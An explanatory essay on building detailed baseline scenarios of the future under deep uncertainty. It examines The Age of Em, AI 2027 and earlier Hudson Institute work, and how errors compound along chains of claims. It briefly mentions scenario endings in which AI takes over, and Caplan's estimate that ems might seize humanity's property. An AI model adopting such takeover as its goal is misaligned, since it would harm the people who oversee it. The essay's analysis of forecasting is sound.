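# Presenting a detailed baseline scenario under deep uncertainty

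## What a detailed baseline scenario is, and what it replaces

A detailed baseline scenario is one specific, self-consistent picture of the future that serves as a starting point for comparing alternatives. Writers use it for subjects where nobody has good grounds for a confident forecast, such as the world economy a century from now or the next few years of artificial intelligence. It replaces the more usual practice of giving only a broad range of outcomes.

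A cautious forecast is that once machines can do most human work, wages may rise or fall a good deal, depending on technology and policy. Almost no outcome would contradict it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson instead predicts that if scanning human brains and running them as software becomes cheap before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, most workers will earn roughly what it costs to rent the hardware they run on. Pay would drop to subsistence because workers could be copied, making the supply of labour unlimited. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a company with a thousand openings for programmers, which finds one very good programmer and copies her a thousand times.

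A reader can disagree with a particular part of that second answer, for example by arguing that governments might restrict copying or that the few people worth copying might hold out for more. Defenders of the method say that such detail makes the scenario easier to correct and gives everyone a definite picture to deviate from. Critics say that errors compound over a long chain of specific claims, and that a single vivid picture comes to seem more likely than it is.

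### Risk and deep uncertainty

The subjects that attract this method share a condition called deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of how to plan decades ahead, apply the term where analysts are ignorant of at least one of three things, or where the people who have to decide disagree about it:

- the right models of how the parts of the system interact
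- the probabilities to put on the key variables
- the value of the different outcomes

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and supplied its own definition. The underlying idea is older. In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, by which he meant unknowns that numerical probabilities describe badly.

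A home insurer faces ordinary risk. It cannot tell which houses will burn, but it has long records of fires, and nobody disputes what a burnt house costs. Standard decision analysis works well here. The insurer lists the consequences of each option, weights each by its probability, and chooses the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues accept this method where there is a solid basis both for limiting the alternatives and for estimating their probabilities.

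The wage question meets none of the three conditions. No society has had copyable workers, so there are no records to estimate probabilities from. Economists can reasonably doubt whether models fitted to human labour markets would apply to such workers. People would also disagree about whether the outcome was bad, since a software worker on subsistence pay could still live in a virtual world where luxuries cost almost nothing.

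Lempert and colleagues argue that asking experts for their probabilities does not get around the difficulty, because experts consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised. They also expect each side in a dispute with many parties, such as the one over climate policy, to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. And people modelling the far future cannot check a model in the usual way, by repeatedly comparing its predictions with data. Lempert and colleagues conclude that any single story about the future, or any small number of them, is bound to be wrong, and they recommend testing policies against very large numbers of computer-generated futures. People who write a single baseline can accept nearly all of this diagnosis, but they dispute that a story is a poor starting point because it is bound to be wrong.

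### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and baselines

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached. A projection is a calculation of what would happen if certain conditions held, and someone can make one without believing that they will hold.

Readers easily mistake projections for forecasts. Roger Revelle gave an example in a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. In 1935 an American planning commission estimated that the population of the United States would be 165 million by 1990. The man who organised the work pointed out that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. According to Revelle, everybody accepted the number and ignored the condition, and by 1965 the country already had 190 million people. The figure was badly wrong as a forecast, but as a projection it was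 never tested, because birth rates did not stay low. Similarly, a future without brain emulation would neither refute Hanson's claim about wages nor earn him any credit for it.

In everyday speech, a "scenario" is an imagined sequence of events. Professional planners use the word for one of a small set of stories, usually three or four, that together should span the plausible range. Lempert and colleagues describe a single scenario as "like a one-legged stool". Each story must be internally consistent but need not be likely.

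A baseline scenario breaks with that convention because its author works out one picture at length and puts it at the centre. In a review on the same blog as *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, Anders Sandberg noted that this was unusual and reported Hanson's remark that futurists seem to treat the single self-consistent scenario as taboo. Sandberg described Hanson's picture as a "vivid prototype" somewhere in the middle of the space of possibilities. A baseline fits awkwardly between the other categories because its author often chooses likely options, as a forecaster would, but does not expect the whole scenario to come true.

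### Some probability

A few ideas from probability theory make it possible to say exactly what is awkward about it. The numbers below are invented.

Let E stand for "cheap brain emulation arrives before other human-level AI" and W for "most wages fall to subsistence". Suppose someone thinks E has a probability of 0.2. If E happens, they give W a probability of 0.8, and if E does not happen, 0.05. The 0.8 is a conditional probability, written P(W | E). The joint probability, the chance that E and W both happen, is

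P(E and W) = P(E) × P(W | E) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The marginal probability of W is its chance of happening by any route. It adds the cases without emulation:

P(W) = 0.16 + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.20.

So this person can say that subsistence wages have an 80 per cent chance if the scenario occurs, and believe that their overall chance is only 20 per cent. Both estimates are correct, but a reader who overlooks the "if" will overestimate the overall chance by a factor of four.

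The chain rule extends the joint probability to longer lists of claims. Add a third claim, D, that the economy doubles every month, and give it a probability of 0.5 if E and W are both true. Then

P(E and W and D) = P(E) × P(W | E) × P(D | E and W) = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08.

Every added claim that is less than certain lowers the joint probability. But each factor is conditional on the claims before it, so the joint probability falls much more slowly when the claims support one another than when they are independent. Suppose the marginal probability of D is 0.09. Multiplying the three marginals as if the claims were independent would give 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.09, or 0.0036, which is less than a twentieth of the right answer.

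The mode of a distribution is its most likely value, and the median is the point with half the probability on each side. The two can be years apart. For example, a forecaster might give a technology a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, 10 per cent in 2030, and a long tail of smaller chances after that. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2030 because the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is only 47 per cent.

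The modal path is the most probable whole course of events. Suppose a road forks three times, and at each fork a driver turns left with probability 0.6, regardless of earlier turns. The most probable route is left, left, left, but its probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so nearly four in five drivers take another route.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many claims a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them come true. Judging calibration requires many resolved claims, and one miss shows very little. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. For example, anyone who gives heads a 50 per cent chance before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated.

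### Kahn and Wiener's standard world

The single worked-out baseline predates Hanson. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American policy research organisation, set out most of the method in *The Year 2000* (1967). They summarised it in the same issue of *Daedalus* that carried Revelle's story about the census figures. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, counts the book among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism.

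They began with thirteen long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, which they called collectively the "multifold trend". These included economic growth, urbanisation, the spread of literacy and a growing capacity for mass destruction. Next they divided the century into blocks of thirty-three years and looked for what happened in each that someone at its start would not have expected. Then they projected measurable quantities such as population, national product and energy use.

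The result was what Kahn and Wiener called a "surprise-free" projection, one that seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. Simple extrapolation gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, while their surprise-free figure, which took account of theory and other evidence, was 6.4 billion. For the established nations, the projection left out invasion, civil war, famine, depression and most of the other upheavals that had dominated the previous two-thirds of a century. They knew this looked odd, and wrote that it would be very surprising if any period of thirty-three years failed to produce many surprises. A projection can be the most likely single path and still be improbable, because each particular upheaval may be less likely than its absence even when it is close to certain that some upheaval will come.

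Kahn and Wiener built the "standard world" from this projection by combining the most likely predictions into a coherent whole and adding detail, including a table that sorted the world's countries by their expected economic level in 2000. They said they would not care to defend the exact ranking. They explained that over a long range, often no course of events looks clearly more likely than the others, so anyone who wants to explore a prediction has to make almost arbitrary choices and to some extent "make them up". Hanson faced the same problem half a century later. He picks the most likely option when one stands out and otherwise leans towards a simple one.

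Kahn and Wiener placed eight "canonical variations" around the standard world. Two had more international integration, three had more inward-looking nations, and three had greater disorder, though without a large central war. Within each group the variations differed in political theme, such as a weakened Communist movement or a dynamic Europe or Japan. The scheme still used numerical ranges to describe uncertainty. American national product, $692 billion in 1965, might reach nearly $4,000 billion by 2000 or stay below $1,500 billion. Kahn and Wiener suggested that for a sceptical reader, the standard world's main use might be as a norm for comparison and disagreement.

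A later memorandum from the same institute made that purpose explicit. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) introduced the first of ten alternative projections for 1975 to 2000 and asked readers to treat it as a device for "eliciting and structuring disagreements", not as a prediction. They said that several colleagues shared their expectations and others differed significantly. But they also made a soft prediction when they wrote that they would be much less surprised to see events go roughly as described than otherwise.

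### *The Age of Em* and *AI 2027*

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and an "em" is his term for a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is accurate enough to respond as that person would. An em needs no biological body, can run faster or slower than a human, and can be copied like any other file. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, Hanson requires three technologies: fast, cheap computers; fast, cheap brain scanners; and good models of brain cells. His defining assumptions are that these technologies exist and that ems come before other human-level AI. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) calls the assumptions "moderately controversial" and most doubts those that depend on intelligence being hard to understand. Hanson then works out what would follow for wages, cities, law, romance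 and even swearing. In his baseline the economy doubles at least every month, compared with about every fifteen years today, and the whole era may last only a calendar year or two. Apart from the ems themselves, he keeps the picture as ordinary as he can. As Sandberg's review observes, things go on as they have historically, or as mainstream models predict, unless something in the scenario gives a strong reason for a change. Readers still found the scenario hard to accept. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, praised many points as excellent but called others overconfident, ranging "from speculative to insane".

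*AI 2027* does not open with a comparable "if". Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it on 3 April 2025 as the work of the AI Futures Project, and called it their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, rewrote the text to make it readable. The other authors are Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The story starts in mid-2025, moves forward a few months at a time to superhuman AI in 2027, and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". It includes specific details throughout. For example, a fictional company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months, and its model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, two hundred times the figure given for GPT-4. The stated goal is predictive accuracy, which puts *AI 2027* closer to a forecast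 than *The Age of Em*, though Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal, or most likely, year at the time of publication and that their medians had been somewhat later.

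## How a baseline scenario is built, one choice at a time

*The Age of Em* and *AI 2027* are each built from many small decisions, in which the author picks one answer from several. Hanson works through a society topic by topic, while Kokotajlo works through events in chronological order. Both explain how they chose, so readers can check how far their rules for choosing support a claim that the scenario is likely.

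### Hanson's rules

Hanson describes his procedure in only a few sentences of his book. Anders Sandberg quotes them in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* Hanson starts with defining assumptions, collects arguments about what else tends to be true when those assumptions hold, and combines them into a consistent picture. When one answer to a question is clearly the most likely, he chooses it. When several answers look about equally likely, or he cannot tell which is likelier, he tends to choose a "simple" one, meaning one that is easier to analyse.

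Hanson compares this to the study of the past. Historians anchor their accounts in documents and fossils and fill the gaps with theory. In the Los Angeles Review of Books interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he said that he does much the same with fewer details, and that his defining assumptions also serve as anchors.

Some of Hanson's assumptions get less attention than the arrival of ems. He assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that engineers can make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an em. If engineers could change ems more freely, ems might soon stop resembling people, and research on human behaviour would be a poor guide to them. He also assumes that other AI research will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive, so employers will want em labour for a substantial period.

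Hanson chose ems partly for their probability and partly because few people were studying them. When critics told him that ordinary AI was more likely, he replied that perhaps a hundred times as many people were working on it, that it was probably not a hundred times as likely, and that the first people to study a scenario learn the most for their effort. Sandberg adds that neuroscience and economics constrain a world of ems, whereas it is hard to say anything about a world of minds designed from scratch. So a preference for what can be analysed shapes the scenario before Hanson makes any predictions.

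Robin Hanson deliberately applies conventional theory in *The Age of Em*. In the *Introduction*, he says he tries not to be creative or contrarian, apart from asking an unusual question in unusual detail. He starts with physics and electrical engineering, then turns to economics and business, and ends with sociology and psychology. He calls the results "educated and often weak guesses".

Hanson also decided against building formal models. He defended that decision in May 2015, with the book in draft, in George Mason University's grant proposal *AI As Software Broad Analysis*. He had many years of experience with mathematical models, but on the em project he found that he gained more insight for the effort from a mostly qualitative search that covered many topics before going deep on any. Formal models are slow to build, and each covers a narrow question. He granted that some considerations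 become clear only in a formal model, but his first priority was to make sure that nobody had neglected the basic ones.

The proposal was for Hanson to spend three years applying the same procedure, which is not specific to ems, to a second scenario with different premises. In this scenario, human-level AI would come from a steady accumulation of software tools, no single actor would dominate, and the costs and value of software would follow patterns already familiar from the industry. Hanson would spend the first year collecting models of software costs and productivity, the second applying them to AI near the human level, and the third refining the results for publication.

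The George Mason University proposal also explains why the book largely omits the transition to the em world. A partial emulation of a brain has little economic value, so Hanson expected ems to arrive abruptly. He found that transition especially hard to forecast, so he concentrated on the world after it. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review of the book, Baum (2017) complains that the creation of the em world is discussed only in subsections of chapters 12 and 28, when it belongs at the beginning.

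### One chain from *The Age of Em*

The path from copying to economic growth shows how the rules work in practice, and how much each step takes for granted.

**Copying.** Anyone with blank hardware and access to an em can make a second worker with the same memories and skills, who then has separate experiences. Hanson thinks many different legal systems could govern copying. The rest of the book relies on people usually creating ems whenever there is a job worth a few times the cost of the hardware. This assumes that governments do not jointly restrict copying. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict it, but says this would need a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

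**Wages.** The previous link makes labour abundant, and competition then pushes pay down. Hanson predicts that once the scans of a thousand people compete for jobs and a thousand useful mental tweaks are available, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. If those cost $2 an hour, almost nobody would earn more than about $8. The prediction assumes that ems are "competitively supplied", as the book puts it in a sentence Caplan quotes at Econlib. This means that a thousand competitors must be enough to push wages down, and that they must not band together to hold out for more.

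**Selection.** A copy of a mediocre lawyer takes up as much hardware as a copy of an excellent one, so employers have little reason to run the mediocre one. Hanson concludes that most ems will be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, and that they will be about as exceptional as Olympic medallists or heads of state. He expects them to be hard-working, conscientious and fond of their jobs. These conclusions assume that employers can find the most productive people, that a few people can do many jobs well, and that the most productive people tend to have these traits.

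Caplan, at Econlib (2016), argued that the whole analysis depends on this link and that no standard theory covers it. He expected humans to copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, in which case at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson considers slavery possible but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

**Clans.** Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. Since most ems descend from about a thousand people, most wages go to about a thousand clans. He expects copies to trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins. He therefore expects clans to borrow, negotiate pay and bear legal liability as units. This assumes that trust survives as the copies' experiences diverge, and that ems have some legal standing of their own.

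**Growth.** An em economy can grow faster than an industrial one because its factories can make the hardware for new workers as fast as they make other capital. In an industrial economy, workers can't multiply as fast as factories can. Hanson estimates the em economy's growth rate in two ways. One starts from the time factories take today to produce their own mass in goods. The other, in the *Introduction* and the chapters after it, extends a historical pattern. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth sped up by a factor of about 250 at the first transition and about 67 at the second. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three and twelve weeks.

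This link assumes that the pattern will hold again. Hanson calls such predictions "clearly fantastic" and notes that they come from a few data points and regularities that nobody understands well.

Laid out this way, the argument branches. Clans depend on selection, which depends on copying, but the growth estimate depends directly on copying and would still hold if clans never formed. Caplan's test of the book partly supports this. Hanson had challenged him to judge it on five randomly chosen pages, which Caplan did at Econlib. He rejected much of the material on clans because he thought ems owned by humans would have no reason to form them. But he accepted Hanson's claims that growth would be faster because an em economy would be more competitive, especially if ems were robot-like, and because productive firms could expand quickly by copying whole teams. He doubted Hanson's other reasons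 for faster growth, such as reduced product variety and stronger urban concentration, and he took "much faster" to mean a few extra percentage points a year, far less than a doubling every month. Afterwards he was inclined to lower his estimate of Hanson's errors from 90 per cent to 80.

### One year at a time

Kokotajlo's method produces a different structure, because each year depends on all the years before it. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) describes writing a history of 2022, conditioning on it (treating everything in it as having happened), writing a history of 2023, and repeating the process. He posted the essay in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for a workshop on writing such stories.

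In the entry for 2023, the largest AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train, and going further looks hard, so in 2024 companies spend their money on refining models instead of training bigger ones. The excitement of 2022 and 2023 has also raised expectations beyond what the products can meet, so it starts to fade in 2024. In 2025 developers combine models into what Kokotajlo calls bureaucracies, where several model runs divide up a task, and one such system learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. In 2026 companies use the technology developed for Diplomacy to make AI assistants that finally work.

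Kokotajlo wrote this way partly because serious discussion of the future mostly takes place in abstractions, such as how fast the economy will accelerate, and he thought concrete stories were a neglected complement. He knew of people who had found the AI researcher Paul Christiano's stories of disaster useful, but those had no dates or numbers. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, had said he wanted a history giving world output for every year up to an intelligence explosion, because the only consistent one he could write himself was ridiculously fast. Kokotajlo also expected to learn from the attempt, since spelling out a possibility can make it seem more or less plausible.

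His most interesting reason is that writing forwards removes much of the temptation to accept unlikely events for the sake of an ending. Most authors know how a story will end and arrange events to get there. They will accept an unlikely event in the middle if the plot requires it, and a reader may not notice, because each event follows smoothly from the last. An author writing forwards has to ask only what would happen next.

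Building a scenario one choice at a time does not remove the author's expectations about where things are heading. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo described his underlying trends and models as a skeleton and the story as the flesh on it. Some of the story's numbers came directly from those trends and models. For example, he used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that training that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 would cost ten million by 2025, with better methods and cheaper computing each cutting the cost by a factor of ten. The published story stops at 2026, but in his unfinished draft of 2027, AI takes over. He said that readers who expected advanced AI to be decades away had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was going.

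Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked Daniel Kokotajlo how he had made each prediction. He said he kept asking what the obvious next step was. Models that predict text can be trained to write it, which gives chatbots. Chatbots can be trained to write notes to themselves while working out an answer, and then several of them can check each other's work. The sequence held up well, but one link did not. Companies did build AI agents by 2025, but they trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. The game Diplomacy, which he had linked to their development, played no part. A year-by-year scenario can predict two events correctly and still be wrong about how one led to the other.

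Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted, and that at numerous points he found his own next step implausible but could not think of a better one and moved on. Some of the yearly entries also seem inconsistent with each other. The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) in 2023, and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet the 2025 entry describes them as "trillions of parameters big already". Even when each year is conditioned on the previous one, someone has to go back and check that the entries are consistent.

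### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* uses much the same method, with more people and more revision. The team worked on it for over half a year, according to AI Futures Project's *Our first project*. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on comments from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a crisis in assigned roles.

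They say they were not aiming for any particular ending, and the first one they reached was the "race", in which AI takes over. They then wrote the "slowdown", which went through several versions, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

The two endings therefore have different origins. The authors reached the race ending by asking what would happen next. For the slowdown, they knew what sort of ending they wanted before they started, an approach Kokotajlo had warned against in 2021. That does not make the slowdown impossible or even unlikely, but readers who see the two endings side by side can easily mistake them for forecasts produced in the same way.

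The same team, AI Futures Project, has since used step-by-step construction in *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. The scenario describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Kokotajlo's, with a scenario whose ending is the forecast and whose steps are only an illustration. The book's companion web page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, explains that the story follows one arbitrary route among many that all lead to the same endpoint.

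### The likeliest steps and the likeliest whole

Choosing the most probable option at each step does not always produce the most probable scenario. Suppose the first event is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. Events could go in many directions after A, so its most probable continuation has a probability of only 0.35, while the most probable continuation after B has a probability of 0.9. The most probable scenario that starts with A then has a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.36 for the one that starts with B.

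| First step | Best continuation | Whole path |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 |
| B: 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

An author who works forwards takes A, because it is more likely than B, and then takes the most likely continuation of A. The finished path has a probability of 0.21, but the discarded path through B has a probability of 0.36. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure greedy, because it takes the best immediate option without looking ahead. To find the modal path, the author would have to work out the continuations of both A and B and then compare the complete paths.

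The greedy author still picks the most likely first event. A comes first six times in ten, so a reader who cares mostly about next year should prefer the path that starts with A. In this sense, *AI 2027* can reasonably present its opening periods as a best guess. The case for calling the story a best guess weakens as it goes on, even if every judgement was sound.

In 2021, Kokotajlo said that he knew of no other trajectory that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible. That claim compares whole paths, so an author can't establish it by writing a single path forwards, without working out some of the alternatives in the same detail. Scrapping a draft and starting again helps only if the second attempt takes seriously some of the early branches that the first dropped. Kokotajlo's habit of accepting an implausible step and moving on is also a warning sign. When the best available continuation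 looks weak, as with the 0.35 after A, the author may need to reconsider B.

Hanson makes his choices topic by topic rather than year by year, but he can run into the same problem. If he settles wages first and the structure of cities afterwards, the likeliest answer about wages may leave every answer about cities doubtful. Checking for self-consistency, as he does, would not reveal this, since both paths in the example are consistent. In principle, he can work in any order and revise more freely than Kokotajlo, because he is describing a single period rather than a sequence.

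Which complete scenario is most likely also depends on how finely the author divides up the possibilities, so "the most likely scenario" means little unless someone says how much detail counts as a different scenario. Suppose that the second most likely continuation of A has a probability of 0.3 and differs from the most likely one only in some minor detail. An author who ignored that detail would merge the two, giving a continuation with probability 0.65 and a path with probability 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. The path through A would now be more likely than the path through B, although nothing about the world had changed.

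### The price of a simple option

Hanson's second rule is to prefer the simple option when none stands out. This doesn't make the scenario less likely if the options are equally likely. But he also applies the rule when he cannot tell which option is likelier, and then it could lower the scenario's probability by an unknown amount. Suppose that a scenario contains ten independent questions of this kind, and that for each one the simple answer has a probability of 0.3 and the most likely answer 0.4. Each simple answer looks reasonable on its own, but choosing it all ten times gives a scenario only about one-eighteenth as likely as the one made from the most likely answers, because (0.3/0.4)^10 is about 0.056.

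The errors may also all be in the same direction. An economy with little regulation is simpler to analyse than one full of special rules, but nearly all the alternatives to it have more regulation. Hanson intends his baseline to be the centre of a cluster of similar scenarios, but a baseline built from many simple assumptions is more likely to sit near the edge. He seems aware of this, since he writes in the *Introduction* that the actual future will probably be stranger than his scenario.

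Hanson accepts this drawback because a simple baseline makes variations easiest to work out. A physics student first calculates how a ball rolls without friction and adds friction later, and nobody objects that a world without friction is improbable. This is a good reason to use the scenario as a starting point, but it doesn't show that the scenario is likely. The rule also leaves room for the author's tastes when several options seem equally good. Baum suspects that Hanson's longstanding interest in prediction markets explains the pages on them, which Baum thinks have little to do with ems.

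Baum nevertheless reports that Hanson rates his scenario as the most likely one if brain emulation happens. Hanson's rules support only the weaker claim that the scenario is likely at the points where one option clearly stood out. Readers need to know which points those are, and his chapter summary does not always make this clear. For example, he lists competitive, lightly regulated markets among the assumptions he chose because they were either most likely or simple, but does not say which reason applied. His prediction of subsistence wages depends on that assumption.

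## How error compounds along a chain of claims

A scenario can be almost certain to go wrong somewhere even if every choice in it is sensible. Suppose it makes twenty independent claims, each with a probability of 0.8. The chance that all twenty are true is 0.8^20, or about one in 87. Full-length scenarios make far more claims. Hanson, in *My Questions For Bryan*, puts the number of specific forecasts in *The Age of Em* in the hundreds. Even an author who was right 99 times in 100 would have only a 13 per cent chance of getting two hundred independent claims all right. These figures are also conditional on the scenario's defining assumptions. If those assumptions together have a probability of 0.2, the chance that the whole scenario is right is a fifth as large.

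Like Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection, the most probable path leaves out the upheavals that real histories contain. Suppose that thirty different upheavals each have an independent probability of 0.1 of happening during some period. The most probable course of events has none of them, and it is nine times as probable as a course with one particular war and no other upheaval. Yet its probability is only 0.04, and on average three of the thirty upheavals will happen. The author can't fix this by writing in three upheavals, because there are 4,060 ways to choose them and each is very improbable.

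Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives reasons to hope that ems will let ordinary humans live on as wealthy retirees. But ems can run much faster than humans, so many em generations pass in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over a human year would be about 40 per cent, which implies roughly a hundred generations. Peace is by far the most likely outcome in each generation, so an author who always chose the most likely next step would never include a seizure. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era's year or two.

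Caplan's 40 per cent depends on treating the risk in each generation as independent. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance that em society is dangerous, with a 5 per cent risk in every generation, and that otherwise there is no risk. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 per cent, but the total after a hundred generations is only about 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that no generation faces any risk. Caplan would probably reject this version, since he expected the risk to rise as ems developed a separate identity, but in either version the risk at a single step does not determine the risk over the whole sequence.

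### How many claims come true

The chance that all twenty claims are true is 0.012, but the average number of true claims is 20 × 0.8, or 16. This average is the same whether the claims are independent, support one another or conflict, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Dependence changes how much the number of true claims varies around the average. If the twenty claims are independent, between 14 and 18 of them will be true about 84 per cent of the time, and they will almost never all be false. If they are either all true or all false together, there is a 0.8 chance that all twenty are true and a 0.2 chance that none are. The average is still 16, even though the actual number is never 16 in this case.

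An author can partly defend a scenario by pointing out that its claims support one another. Mutual support makes it much more likely that every claim is right, but it also makes it more likely that every claim is wrong, and it does not change the average number of errors. Readers also cannot tell from the average which four claims will fail, though one wrong claim on which fifteen others depend would matter more than four wrong details about fashion.

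### Chains and stars

A set of claims can form a chain or a star. In a chain, the first claim depends on a starting assumption and each later claim depends on the one before it. In a star, every claim depends only on the starting assumption. Suppose the starting assumption is true and there are ten claims, each with a probability of 0.9 if what it depends on is true and 0 if it is not.

In the star, the tenth claim has a probability of 0.9, like all the others. In the chain, it can be true only if the previous nine are, so its probability is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. On average, nine claims come true in the star and about 5.9 in the chain. But the probability that all ten come true is about 0.35 in both, so it doesn't show this difference.

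Most real chains are less strict, because a claim can often come true even when the one before it fails. For instance, ordinary AI could push wages down to subsistence without any brain emulation. If each claim in the chain has a 0.2 chance of coming true when its predecessor fails, the tenth claim's probability rises to about 0.68. Each new probability is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.2 times the chance that the previous claim failed, which gives 0.9, 0.83, 0.78 and so on. The sequence levels off near two-thirds instead of sinking towards zero.

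| Structure | Tenth claim true | All ten true | Average number true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.90 | 0.35 | 9.0 |
| Strict chain | 0.35 | 0.35 | 5.9 |
| Chain with other routes | 0.68 | 0.35 | 7.4 |

A scenario written year by year, such as *AI 2027*, is mostly a chain. Its last claims are usually the most dramatic, and compounding error affects them most, unless they could also come true by another route. AI agents, for example, were developed without relying on a Diplomacy-playing system like the one in Kokotajlo's 2021 story.

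*The Age of Em* is closer to a star than a chain, with many claims that depend directly on copying and on the speed of em minds. A star is sturdier if its central assumptions are true, because an error in one claim need not affect the others. But if ten claims all require an assumption that has only an even chance of being true, there is a 50% chance that all ten fail together. Hanson states his defining assumptions, so readers can allow for them. Caplan thought he had found a more damaging kind, an assumption that half the book depends on but that Hanson hadn't noticed.

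### Errors in multiplied quantities

Some of the numbers in a scenario come from multiplying other numbers, as when Kokotajlo multiplied two to get the cost of training. Longer calculations multiply more numbers, and in the worst case their errors multiply too. If ten numbers were each off by a factor of 2, the answer could be off by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

That happens only when all ten errors are in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, because some factors come out too high and others too low. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of how many there are. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, so the typical error in the product is a factor of 2^3.16, or about 9. With an error that large, an economy estimated to double every month might actually double every three days or every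 nine months, and about a third of the time the error would be even larger.

Errors cancel less when the factors share a bias. With a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of errors, the typical error in the product grows from a factor of 9 to about 20, and with a correlation of 0.5 it grows to about 170. An author who expects rapid progress may well lean towards the fast end of every factor. If this makes each one 20 per cent too high, the product is about six times too high even without any other errors.

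Dividing an estimate into parts helps when different evidence supports each part, as when one comes from hardware prices and another from measurements of software. It helps much less when every part depends on the same hunch about the pace of change.

### The burden of a detail

Few people do calculations like these while reading a story. In his 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky recommended that readers instead "feel every added detail as a burden". He was responding to experiments on the conjunction fallacy, in which people judged a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone. He thought readers tend to average the plausibility of the parts, so a believable detail makes up for an unbelievable one.

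Yudkowsky suggested adding up "absurdities" instead. The absurdity of a claim, measured in bits, is the number of times one would have to halve certainty to reach the claim's probability. A claim with a probability of 1/2 has an absurdity of one bit, and a claim with a probability of 1/16 has four. In his example, someone thinks that Ronald Reagan might well cut federal support to local governments (one bit) but is very unlikely to support unwed mothers (four bits). Both together have an absurdity of five bits, which is a probability of 1/32. Each of the twenty claims at 0.8 has an absurdity of about a third of a bit, and together they add up to 6.4 bits, which is again one in 87.

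Adding the bits is correct only if the two claims are independent. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called JoshSN suggested that Reagan might support unwed mothers as part of a deal to reduce spending. If such a deal raised the probability of the cuts, given the support, to 0.9, the cuts would add only 0.15 bits. Another reader, JDM, answered that the support and the cuts together still could not be more probable than the support alone. Both were right, because a detail that follows closely from earlier claims adds almost no bits but can never reduce the total.

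This gives a rough way to sort a scenario's details by how much each one lowers the scenario's probability. Once Hanson has assumed that anyone can copy workers cheaply and that nobody restricts it, adding low wages lowers the probability only a little. In *AI 2027*, the exact size of the leading company's lead hardly follows from earlier events, so including it lowers the probability nearly as much as if it were independent of them.

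Yudkowsky also wanted readers to separate the details and ask how the author knows each one. He recalled talking to someone impressed by a futurist's theory that universes reproduce because advanced civilisations manufacture black holes. Yudkowsky pointed out that universes are more likely to reproduce at all than to reproduce for that particular reason. Evidence that they reproduce would support that part of the theory but not the explanation. Likewise, evidence that AI agents are improving quickly supports part of *AI 2027*, but not its forecast of how far ahead the leading company will be.

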